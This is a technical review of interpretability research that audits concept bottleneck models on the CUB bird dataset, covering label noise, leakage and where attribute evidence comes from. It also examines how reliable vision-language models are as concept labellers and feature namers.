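
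## Audits of concept bottleneck models: what bird-attribute scores respond to

Testing a detector on labelled photographs measures how well it reproduces the labels, so a detector can score well by reproducing systematic labelling errors. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), the standard dataset for testing concept bottleneck models (CBMs). On CUB, these models predict a bird's species from scores for attributes such as wing colour.

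### How the birds got their labels

CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. According to its 2011 technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, the attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds. There are 312 of them in 28 groups, such as belly colour. For each photograph, a single online worker marked every attribute as present or absent and rated their own certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). The locations of 15 body parts had more checking, since five workers marked each one and the dataset uses the median. (Caltech warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained there may already have seen some of the test birds.)

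Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They also dropped attributes that applied to too few species after the vote, which left 112. The workers' original answers are image-level labels, and the majority-vote labels are class-level labels.

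The majority vote removes random labelling errors. But it also labels a crow as having black wings when its wings are out of view, and labels a female with the male's colours if most photographs of the species show males.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of, about 55% of the pairs, raised agreement to just 84%. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked an attribute as present and the vote had removed it.

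Much of the 82% agreement would be expected by chance, because most attributes are absent from most birds. If a fifth of the labels in each set were "present", two unrelated sets would agree 68% of the time. On that assumption, 82% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

A detector that reported exactly what the workers saw would therefore be 82% accurate on the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues' models were about 97% accurate. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get well above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species, whether or not they are visible. A model could do this most simply by recognising the species and outputting its 112 labels.

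Koh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their jointly trained model identified the right species in 80% of the photographs and got 3.1% of the attribute labels wrong. A model that only identified the species and looked up its attributes would, at the same species accuracy, make equally few attribute errors if the wrong species it picked shared about 84% of their labels with the right ones. That much overlap is plausible, since models tend to confuse similar birds. So 97% attribute accuracy can't show whether the model used the wings in the photograph.

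A detector that uses only what is visible in the image could still score above 82%, because the workers made mistakes. Some marked body and tail attributes in photographs that show only a head. If workers' mistakes explained every disagreement with the class-level labels, a perfect detector would score 100% on those labels without any shortcut.

Labelling mistakes seem to account for part of the disagreement. When Saralajew and colleagues trained two standard kinds of CBM on the image-level labels, the models matched those labels on 80% of pairs but matched the class-level labels, which were not used in training, on 84%. This could be because training averaged out individual mistakes, but it could also have averaged out real differences between birds of the same species. Neither explanation accounts for a model's score when a leg is hidden, because the model can then only guess the leg's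 colour.

### More species information than the attributes contain

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well the attributes identify a species by training three kinds of classifier on the image-level labels alone. The best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. CBMs that start from the photographs exceed 70% accuracy.

This exercise would be trivial with class-level labels, because the vote turned noisy observations into a pattern of 112 labels that is unique to each species.

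The 37.5% is a reference point, as Saralajew and colleagues stress, and a good model can legitimately exceed it. For example, a score can convey how red a wing is, which a yes-or-no label for "red wing" leaves out. The gap could still reflect leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry class information beyond what the named concepts express.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the final class from leakage between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the two conditions as

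I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Cᵢ is the true label for concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, Cⱼ is another concept and Y is the class. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A "red wing" score leaks in the first sense if it is more informative about the species than the presence of a red wing is.

Some models also use species information that is missing from the scores. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the attribute scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's own. They tested concept embedding models, which represent each attribute by a vector as well as a score. With class-level labels, the model's accuracy was 77% and the classifier's was 70%. With image-level labels, the figures were 68% and 52%. In both cases, a linear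 classifier given the internal vectors came close to the model's own accuracy, so the vectors contained the information missing from the scores.

For an ordinary CBM trained on image-level labels, the gap was only one point, 58% against 57%. But its scores still identified 52% of the species when rounded to yes or no. The model's answers about the attributes were more informative about the species than the workers' answers it was trained on.

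### Where the species information enters

To find out how it gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of CBMs with different networks and training objectives. Each model computes a vector zᵢₚ for attribute i at every position p in the photograph, compares it with a learned vector vᵢ for that attribute, and takes the best match as the score:

sᵢ = maxₚ cos(zᵢₚ, vᵢ)

The main variable was the receptive field, the area of the photograph that can influence the vector at one position. In ResNet-50 it covers most or all of the photograph. BagNet-33, a network designed to process only small patches, has a receptive field of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph. The table gives the results for class-level labels. Its last column shows how often a linear classifier identified the species correctly from the final scores.

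| Network | Receptive field | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33, also trained to name the species | 33 × 33 pixels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Attribute accuracy was 5 points lower and species accuracy 29 points lower with 33-pixel patches than with the whole photograph. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the species information in ResNet-50's scores comes from outside the local patch. Some of the drop must have causes other than a flaw in the scores, since a small patch can't show the shape of a long beak and the networks also differ in other ways.

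The last row is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same network as the second row. When that network was also trained to name the species, its attribute scores, such as "red wing", became 12 points more accurate for predicting the species and 20 points less accurate for the attributes they are named after.

A score can also change without matching its attribute any better. In an ordinary CBM all the attributes share one activation vector z, and the score for attribute i is

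vᵢ·z = ‖vᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

A longer z makes every score more extreme. In a standard CBM, the length of z correlated at 0.58 with the number of attributes with scores near their limit. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths of both vectors, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while attribute accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. They conclude that length carries information about the species. The narrower range of the new scores may also have made the species harder to learn.

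### Which part of the bird raises the score

Koh and colleagues had already tested whether CBMs relied on the background. They cut out the birds, pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, and then changed the pairings in the test photographs. CBMs got only about 7% of the attribute labels wrong on these pictures, though they named the wrong species about half the time, compared with 63% for a model without concepts. Each attribute occurs in several species, and therefore on several backgrounds, so any one background is a poor clue to it. But the birds themselves were unchanged, so a model could still use the head to guess the colour of the belly.

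According to Saralajew and colleagues, researchers have suspected since 2021 that bird-attribute scores in concept bottleneck models (CBMs) don't depend only on the relevant body part. That year, Margeloiu and colleagues published maps in which scores for wing pattern or leg colour depended on the whole bird. In 2024, Huang, Song and colleagues tested whether each attribute's map peaked near the right body part, and most attributes failed the test in standard CBMs built on eight different networks. Raman and colleagues (2025) found that masking parts of the birds changed the attribute accuracy of two kinds of CBM by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the masked part was the relevant one.

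BagNet-33 allows a more exact test because its receptive fields are small, so each score comes from one identifiable patch. Saralajew and colleagues counted a score as correctly located if its patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the attribute. They used only photographs in which the worker had marked the attribute with reasonable certainty, the part was visible and the model had detected the attribute.

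| Body part in the attribute's name | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the scores for belly, wing and tail attributes depended mostly on the head. The head is a good clue to the species, and under these labels the species determines every attribute. A model that always relied on the head would do well on head attributes, so the 80% in the first row isn't necessarily a success.

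Image-level labels moved the evidence only slightly closer to the right parts. In a stricter test, the researchers took attributes that two parts can share, such as a colour, and checked whether the score's patch was closer to the named part than to the other one. It was closer in 52% of cases with class-level labels and 57% with image-level labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

They also blurred the relevant part of the bird and measured how far the score fell. For BagNet-33 trained on class-level labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.44, which was 0.36 more than for a random area. The average fall was 0.76 for head attributes and 0.14 for the others. For a concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average fall was 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area. Yet blurring changed that model's species prediction in 19% of cases.

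The fall of 0.034 may understate how much the blurring affected the model internally, because the logistic function flattens large scores. A drop in the raw score from 6 to 4 changes the output only from 0.998 to 0.982. But a user sees the output, which would stay high for a belly that is no longer visible.

Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the score is meant to describe the bird or what is visible in the photograph. An ornithologist who recognises a species from its head can infer the colour of its belly, and a model's belly-colour score based on the head is usually right about the bird too. But such a score does not measure whether that colour is visible in the photograph, and it will be wrong for an unusual individual whose belly is a different colour.

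### Why the final class says little about the scores

Schmalwasser and colleagues show why a CBM doesn't have to get its concepts right to get the species right. They replaced the concept vectors with random directions, which represent no concept, and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and CBMs with the same number of named concepts did only slightly better.

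A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has three activations and they always have the form (x, y, x + y), so that two numbers determine all three. Take the arbitrary weights (1, −1, 2) and (0, −1, 2), and call the two scores "red wing" and "curved beak":

c₁ = x − y + 2(x + y) = 3x + y

c₂ = −y + 2(x + y) = 2x + y

Then x = c₁ − c₂ and y = 3c₂ − 2c₁, so a classifier can recover every activation from the two scores and do whatever the original network did, even though the scores have nothing to do with wings or beaks.

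Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case. Suppose the activations a lie in an m-dimensional subspace with basis U, so that a = Uz. Suppose also that the scores are c = σ(Pa), where P holds K random weight vectors and σ is a reversible function. If K is at least m, the matrix PU has full rank with probability 1, and

a = U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a matrix that undoes PU. A final classifier that first computes a and then applies the original network's last layer reproduces its predictions exactly.

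Real activations don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. If they lie on a curved surface of m dimensions, a related theorem shows that random scores approximately preserve the distances between images. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with the number of activations.

Rounding the scores to yes or no would prevent exact recovery of the activations, but naming a species doesn't require it. Eight yes-or-no scores have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own. A CBM with 112 attributes has far more scores than such a code needs.

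The danger is greatest when the final classifier learns from the model's own scores, because it can adapt to whatever they contain. For example, the probes that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on abstract patterns were only 77% accurate on the Elements test pictures, but a final classifier trained on the probes' scores still named the right class every time. A classifier that instead applied the correct rule for combining concepts into classes was right for 21% of the pictures.

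### Swapping detectors

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same idea to test for leakage. They train several CBMs separately and connect the concept detector of one to the final classifier of another. The combination should work if "red wing" means the same thing in both, but if each model has learned its own way of encoding information in its concept scores, the second classifier won't be able to use the first detector's scores.

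They trained detector and classifier together, minimising

loss = species loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how strongly the model has to match the concept labels. On generated pictures of a single shape, with ten concepts for its form, colour, size and position, and five classes, the results depended heavily on λ:

| λ | Accuracy with own classifier | Accuracy with another model's classifier | Agreement with true concepts |
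|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With a low λ, the models still classified nearly every picture correctly, but their concept scores were close to coin flips and another model's classifier could do little better than guess. A user who looked only at the final accuracy would have noticed nothing. (Koh and colleagues' joint bird model also used 0.01, but they applied it to each of the 112 attributes and added up the results, so the attributes together had a weight of about 1.1.)

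The result was much more favourable on CUB with λ = 1. Across five models, average species accuracy was 70.7% when detectors were paired with their own classifiers and 70.2% when they were paired with another detector's. The detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on birds with and without an attribute, was 91%, and no attribute of the 112 fell below 60%. Shuffling which attribute was which reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance, so their predictions didn't depend only on how many attributes were present. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

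### A shortcut that every detector shares

Swapping classifiers between detectors reveals private codes, but it would miss a shortcut that all the detectors have learned. If all five detectors recognised the species and inferred its attributes from that, their scores would agree, their classifiers would be interchangeable and their measured accuracy would be high, even if none of the scores depended on how the wings looked.

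The training labels make this possible. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used the 112 attributes from Koh and colleagues' preprocessing, which implies class-level labels. Their results also suggest this, since their final classifiers named the right species 98% to 100% of the time when given the true attribute labels, whereas Saralajew and colleagues got no more than 37.5% from image-level labels. All five detectors therefore learned from labels that can be predicted perfectly by recognising the species, without seeing the attribute.

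The remedy that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose shows that scores can become much more interchangeable while matching the true concepts only slightly better. They trained one detector with five final classifiers at once, each receiving the scores with a random fifth missing. On the generated shapes with λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after swapping from 26% to 49%, but agreement with the true concepts only from 57% to 62%.

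One of their bird photographs hints that the detectors identify a species and then fill in the attributes to match. It shows a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird. The five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and gave "all-purpose bill" 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. The two attributes describe different body parts, yet their scores rise and fall together from detector to detector, as they would if some detectors had taken the bird for one species and some for another. The model named the wrong species, a shiny cowbird. One photograph can't establish that the detectors work this way. Their disagreement can still serve as a warning, because over the whole test set the model was wrong more often where they disagreed.

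A direct test needs birds whose attributes don't match their species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 generated images of such birds, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when given that description. The researchers therefore generated two pictures at once from the same starting noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown, and linked the two processes in the early steps. They then filtered the results with a second model and human checks.

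People recognised the new attribute 94% of the time. The best CBM did so 45.7% of the time, which Bader and colleagues describe as worse than chance, since a coin flip would get 50%. That comparison is a little unfair, because a detector that seldom fires will also be below 50%. It is more informative to compare how often a model reports the new attribute with how often it still reports the one that the new attribute replaced:

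| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM, class-level labels | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent CBM, image-level labels | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint CBM, image-level labels | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

"Independent" means the attribute detector and the final classifier were trained separately. Both CBMs trained on class-level labels marked the missing blue crown as present more often than the visible yellow one, although they were about 96% accurate on ordinary CUB photographs. This is strong evidence for the shared shortcut. Training on image-level labels didn't remove the shortcut, because attributes still correlate with species in the photographs even when labels aren't copied from the class to each image. The concept embedding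 model did respond to the change, but it missed the new attribute more than half the time.

Another model in the comparison, which used a separate network for each attribute, predicted the new attribute in 0.4% of the pictures and the old one in none. It was still 79% accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, presumably because it nearly always predicted "absent".

Some of the errors may arise because the pictures are artificial. Bader and colleagues limited this risk by using only species that a standard bird classifier had recognised in all 20 generated test pictures. Detection rates for generated birds with their normal attributes would show how much the artificial pictures still contribute to the errors. Repeating the swapping test on the generated birds with altered attributes would also be useful, since detectors that infer attributes from the species should all give the same wrong answers.

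### Leakage that may do no harm

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a useful model often needs some leakage. Concept lists are rarely complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" must get that information elsewhere or make avoidable mistakes.

To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga gave CBMs only 22 of the CUB attributes. A strict model, whose final classifier learned from the true attribute labels, identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A second, leaky model had 500 additional unnamed activations, which could carry any useful information, and it reached 73.3%. The two models detected the attributes almost equally well. A random bird with an attribute scored higher for it than a random bird without it 93.9% of the time in the strict model and 93.7% in the leaky one.

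Leakage can make a model ignore corrections, because the final classifier may rely on the unnamed activations instead. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an additional training loss:

L = average of −log P(y | x, all concepts set to their true values)

This penalises the model for naming the wrong species y after someone has corrected every attribute, so the final classifier has to learn to use the corrected values. With this loss, correcting attributes improved the leaky model's predictions, and its final classifier relied on much the same attributes as the strict one. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five attributes with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained separately and 2.0 for a leaky model without the additional loss.

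Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that stands for the concept and a remainder Rᵢ, and two conditions hold:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

X is the image, R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The first condition requires the remainders to contain everything about the class that the listed concepts leave out. The second requires C̄ᵢ to add as much about the class as the concept itself does.

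These conditions are about predicting the class, and they don't mention where in the image the evidence comes from. Under class-level labels, "yellow belly" is a fact about the species. A score that worked out the species from the head and then looked up the belly could satisfy both conditions. The 93.7% has the same limitation, since Espinosa Zarlenga presumably used class-level labels as well. (With image-level labels, 22 attributes could hardly have identified more species than Saralajew and colleagues got from all 112.)

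Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign when the concept list is incomplete, but they want to know where the additional information is before they credit the concepts with a model's accuracy. Its location also matters to someone reading the scores. Species information in the 500 unnamed activations doesn't change the "yellow belly" score, but if it is in the score itself, the score can be high for a bird whose belly is hidden or white.

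## Checks on labels made by vision-language models

Few image collections have human labels for the concepts a researcher cares about, so many researchers use a vision-language model (VLM) to produce the labels. Some use the VLM to label which concepts each image contains, then train a probe or a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on those labels. Others show the VLM images that activate a neuron or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, and use it to name what the neuron or feature responds to. Wrong labels can teach a probe the wrong concept. A wrong name misleads anyone who reads the feature's activations, although it doesn't change the feature itself.

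### From a similarity to a label

CLIP's cosine similarity between an image and a text such as "tail" has no natural cutoff for deciding whether a tail is present. Label-free CBMs avoid choosing one by training a layer to reproduce the similarities. VLG-CBM gets yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around anything in an image that matches a text. A third option is to ask a chat model whether the concept is present.

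Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, convert the similarity s into a probability:

P(concept | image) = σ(a(s + b))

Here σ is the logistic function, and a and b are two numbers fitted to human labels on ImageNet. They use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained to judge separately whether each image and text match. CLIP's usual procedure scores captions relative to one another, which works badly when an image contains several of the concepts.

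If a = 100 and b = −0.17, a similarity of 0.17 gives a probability of 50%, while 0.19 gives 88% and 0.15 gives 12%. With values like these, a change in similarity of a few hundredths can change the label.

### A "tail" score without a tail

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's similarity depends on the concept being visible. They chose a class that normally has a certain part, as a kit fox has a tail, and a second class that never has it. They then compared three groups of images: the first class with the part visible, the first class with the part not visible, and the second class. The images came from ImageNet, CUB and MonumAI, a collection of monuments labelled with parts such as arches and columns. The table gives the average scores, which appear to be cosine similarities multiplied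 by 100:

| Collection | Usual class, part visible | Usual class, part not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

On ImageNet, the class made a difference of 4.36 and the visible part made a difference of 0.17. With a = 100 as above, a difference of 4.36 would raise a probability of 50% to 99%, while 0.17 would raise it to 54%. A "tail" label based on these scores would mostly indicate whether that kind of animal has a tail.

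Kazmierczak and colleagues repeated the random draw of images ten times for each combination of classes and part. The group without the part had the higher average score in 40% of cases on MonumAI and ImageNet and in 50% on CUB. If the part made no difference, we would expect 50%. When single images of the usual class were compared instead of group averages, the chance that an image with the part scored higher than one without it was between 48.5% and 55%.

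However, Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. CLIP might therefore respond a little to tails, but the larger, clearer foxes in the tailless images could cancel the effect. Editing only the tail out of a photograph would separate the two effects. Either way, a user can't tell from the raw score whether the tail is there.

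They also tried to improve the score. CLIP's image vector is approximately a sum of contributions from its attention heads at each image patch, so the similarity can be split up in the same way. Their method gives more weight to heads whose contributions overlap with human outlines of the concept. This raised the chance of ranking a pair of images correctly to 53% on CUB, 59% on MonumAI and 60% on ImageNet, which is still too low for labelling single images. It lowered the class accuracy of a CLIP-based CBM by less than one percentage point.

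Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. They scored concepts in separate regions of CUB photographs and checked whether the highest score fell on the bird. In photographs of indigo buntings, the highest score for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird 96.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which these birds don't have.

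This test covers two concepts and one species out of 200. Its percentages are consistent with counts of 58 and 1 out of 60 photographs. It also counts a hit anywhere on the bird, so a score for "blue-gray body" that peaked on the head would pass. The two findings are compatible, because CLIP can locate the bird and still give it a score for a part that is out of view. Ozdemir and colleagues also report that images classified as "sea" got high scores for "a hammock" and "a paddleboard" when neither was visible.

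### Model-made labels against human ones

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three models with existing annotations. They used rendered 3D shapes, photographs of celebrities with 39 attributes such as hair colour and glasses, and CUB with 112 attributes. LLaVA-Phi3 is a small chat model that answers questions about images. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over concepts:

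| Source of labels | Rendered shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These are "macro" averages, which usually give "present" and "absent" equal weight. If so, guessing would get a recall of 0.5 on the celebrities and birds, and CLIP did only slightly better. All three models did badly on the rendered shapes, although the concepts are simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the pictures differ too much from the models' training images.

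Grounding DINO's result on birds looks suspiciously good. At a base rate of 20%, the detector would have agreed with the reference labels on about 97% of image–attribute pairs. The people who looked at the photographs agreed with CUB's class-level labels on only 82%, and the list of 112 attributes suggests that Debole and colleagues used class-level labels too. A detector could reach 97% if researchers prompted it only with attributes listed for the photographed species, but then someone would have to know the species already.

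Debole and colleagues also trained CBMs on the model-made labels. On the celebrity photographs, the task was to predict gender, and every CBM reached an F1 of at least 0.95. On the paper's measure of concept accuracy, the CBMs trained on model-made labels scored 0.32 to 0.51, compared with 0.75 for one trained on human labels. On birds, a label-free CBM was nearly as good at naming species as the CBM trained on human labels (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69), but its concept accuracy was 0.25 against 0.91.

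They describe this measure as the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. If so, an average of 0.25 over 112 attributes would mean that reversing every score produces a fairly good detector, which is hard to believe. The low values would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about the base rate. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the numbers.

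The celebrity scores also leaked information about gender, so a score named after something irrelevant to gender could still help to predict it. To measure this leakage, Debole and colleagues sorted the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with gender, starting with the weakest. They then trained a classifier to predict gender from the first concept, from the first two and so on, and checked how much better it did with the CBM's scores than with the true labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.41 for the CBM trained on human labels, 0.92 with Grounding DINO's labels and 0.99 with LLaVA's.

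A small number of human labels can help. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label a few images, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes nearby points get similar predictions, spreads those labels through the VLM's activation space. The influence of one image on another falls with the squared distance between their activations:

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

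The numbers α and ρ are fitted to the data. Unlike a linear probe, this method also gives less certain predictions for images far from the labelled ones. It predicted concepts more accurately than CBMs based on VLM labels alone, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the images.

### Why repeated errors do more harm than random ones

Two sets of labels with the same number of errors can produce very different probes. For example, a set of 300 photographs might include 100 with no sky, 100 with a clear sky and 100 with a cloudy sky. A layer might have one activation that is 1 when sky is visible and 0 otherwise, and another that is 1 when clouds are visible and 0 otherwise.

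Suppose a VLM applies both the "sky" and "clouds" labels whenever it detects a sky. The "clouds" label is wrong for the 100 clear skies. A probe trained on these labels can match all of them by putting weight only on the sky activation and ignoring the cloud activation. It will then predict clouds in every clear sky, and more training photographs won't change this.

Suppose instead that 100 of the 300 "clouds" labels are wrong at random, a third in each group. Two-thirds of the cloudy photographs and one-third of the others then have the label. The best fit is

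score = 1/3 + 1/3 × (cloud activation)

which is 0.67 with clouds and 0.33 without. At a threshold of 0.5, this probe makes no mistakes at all.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a general condition. Let δ be the machine's label minus the true one, so that it is 1 for a false "present", −1 for a false "absent" and 0 for a correct label. A probe that fits the machine's labels as well as possible is also the best fit to the true labels if the average of

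δ(x) × fⱼ(x)

over all images x is zero for every activation fⱼ. In the clear-sky example, the average for the sky activation is 100/300, so true labels would pull the probe away from where the machine's labels left it.

The condition is stricter than a yes-or-no detector needs. Random flips also violate it, because a flip changes the label by −1 on images with the concept and by 1 on the others. These flips shrink the scores towards the middle, as in the cloud example, but the images stay on the correct side of the threshold as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

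Labelling errors that depend on what is in the image are especially harmful because they are likely to recur in similar images, where a probe can learn them. A bias towards "yes" that ignores the image could mostly be corrected by moving a threshold. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined false "yes" answers about attributes in three families of open VLMs and found errors that depend on the image. The strength of the visual evidence, as represented in the model, explained individual false answers better than a bias towards "yes" for certain words. That word bias did correlate with the false-positive rate across 49 colour words (0.42), but there was no relationship for materials.

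### Measuring the repeated errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the effect on Elements, the generated pictures that each have one shape, colour and texture. They trained concept detectors on four sets of labels for the same pictures. One set contained the true labels with 25% flipped at random, and the others came from CLIP, DINOv3 (a vision model from Meta) and Grounding DINO. The last column of the table shows how often the correct rule for combining shape, colour and texture gave the right one of 36 classes.

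| Source of training labels | Agreement with those labels | Agreement with true labels | Right class by the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 4% |

The detector trained on DINOv3's labels agreed best with held-out labels from its own source, so someone who checked the four detectors this way would choose it. But on the true labels, it scored 40 points below the detector trained on random errors. Training a classifier on the detectors' scores would have been no better as a check, since the classifier was correct at least 99% of the time with all four.

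The CLIP and DINOv3 detectors predicted the right class far more often than their low concept accuracy suggests. Their scores probably ranked the colours and shapes fairly well, but with badly placed thresholds. Grounding DINO, by contrast, rarely detected the concepts in these pictures, and the detector trained on its labels got most of its 85% accuracy by correctly marking absent concepts as absent.

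To measure how systematic the label errors were, Schmalwasser and colleagues averaged the absolute correlation between the errors and each activation. The result was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. But the three values are close, and the detector trained on Grounding DINO's labels did worst with the correct rule, so the measure is a poor guide to choosing among the three models.

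The measure separates model-made errors from random ones. In a further test on the first 50 CUB attributes, the errors of all three models correlated significantly with the network's activations, while the errors in labels with 40% random flips did not. CUB's reference labels are themselves noisy, however. Calculating the correlation requires true labels, so an analyst without them would first need people to label a sample.

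### Newer models as annotators

CLIP dates from 2021, and the chat model that Debole and colleagues tested was small even by 2025 standards. Much stronger models are now available, but they still make mistakes about what is in a picture.

*NOBODY Was There* (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon to caption images with no person in them. More than half of each model's captions mentioned a person. The captions also moved further from human ones with each GPT generation, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If half the images in a dataset showed people, "person" labels taken from such captions would have precision below 67%, even with perfect recall. The models might answer more accurately if asked directly whether a person is visible, so this result shouldn't be read as their general false-positive rate.

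Vision-language models can also answer direct questions wrongly when a picture contradicts common sense. *CDH-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 93% of yes-or-no questions correctly on pictures that fit common sense but only 64% on pictures that contradict it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88% on the first kind and 90% on the second. GPT-5.4 might therefore make the same mistake as the CBMs that reported a blue crown on a blue jay whose crown was yellow, while Gemini 3.1 Pro seems less likely to. Anyone who plans to use a model as an annotator should test that particular model.

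Vision-language models also miss concepts that are present. *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on extracting the attributes of industrial products from several images at once. The attributes they listed were usually correct, with precision between 86% and 94%, but the best model found only half of the attributes. An unlisted attribute is therefore weak evidence that the product lacks it, and an analyst who labelled every unlisted attribute "absent" would put at least half of the true examples among the negatives. Recall was usually 15 to 34 points higher when the models processed each image separately. *ConceptScope* (2025) found that captions from BLIP-2, an older model, described general traits but often left out the specific concept of interest.

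Comparing several images seems to make attributes particularly hard to judge. On *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 78% on object presence and 58% on attributes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 75% and 58%. Both are now well behind the best models.

Some of the models' apparent errors are errors in the human labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) rescored models on ImageNet with revised labels that also accept equivalent category names. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points, while the strongest of the networks trained on labelled images gained almost nothing. Those networks may have learned to reproduce mistakes in the original labels, which the original scoring would have counted as correct. When a strong VLM's label differs from an old one, it is therefore worth having a person check the image.

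None of these benchmarks involved training a probe on the models' answers. A probe trained on labels from a model with 90% precision could still learn the wrong concept if the model's errors all occurred in the same kind of picture.

### Names for features

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) named each feature by showing GPT-4.1 up to 24 images that activate it, usually together with images that don't, and asking for a short description. They then tested the description on up to 100 new images that activate the feature and an equal number that don't. GPT-4.1 judged whether the description applied to each image, without seeing the activations. The researchers' measure, semantic label quality, is how closely these judgments agreed with whether the feature was active.

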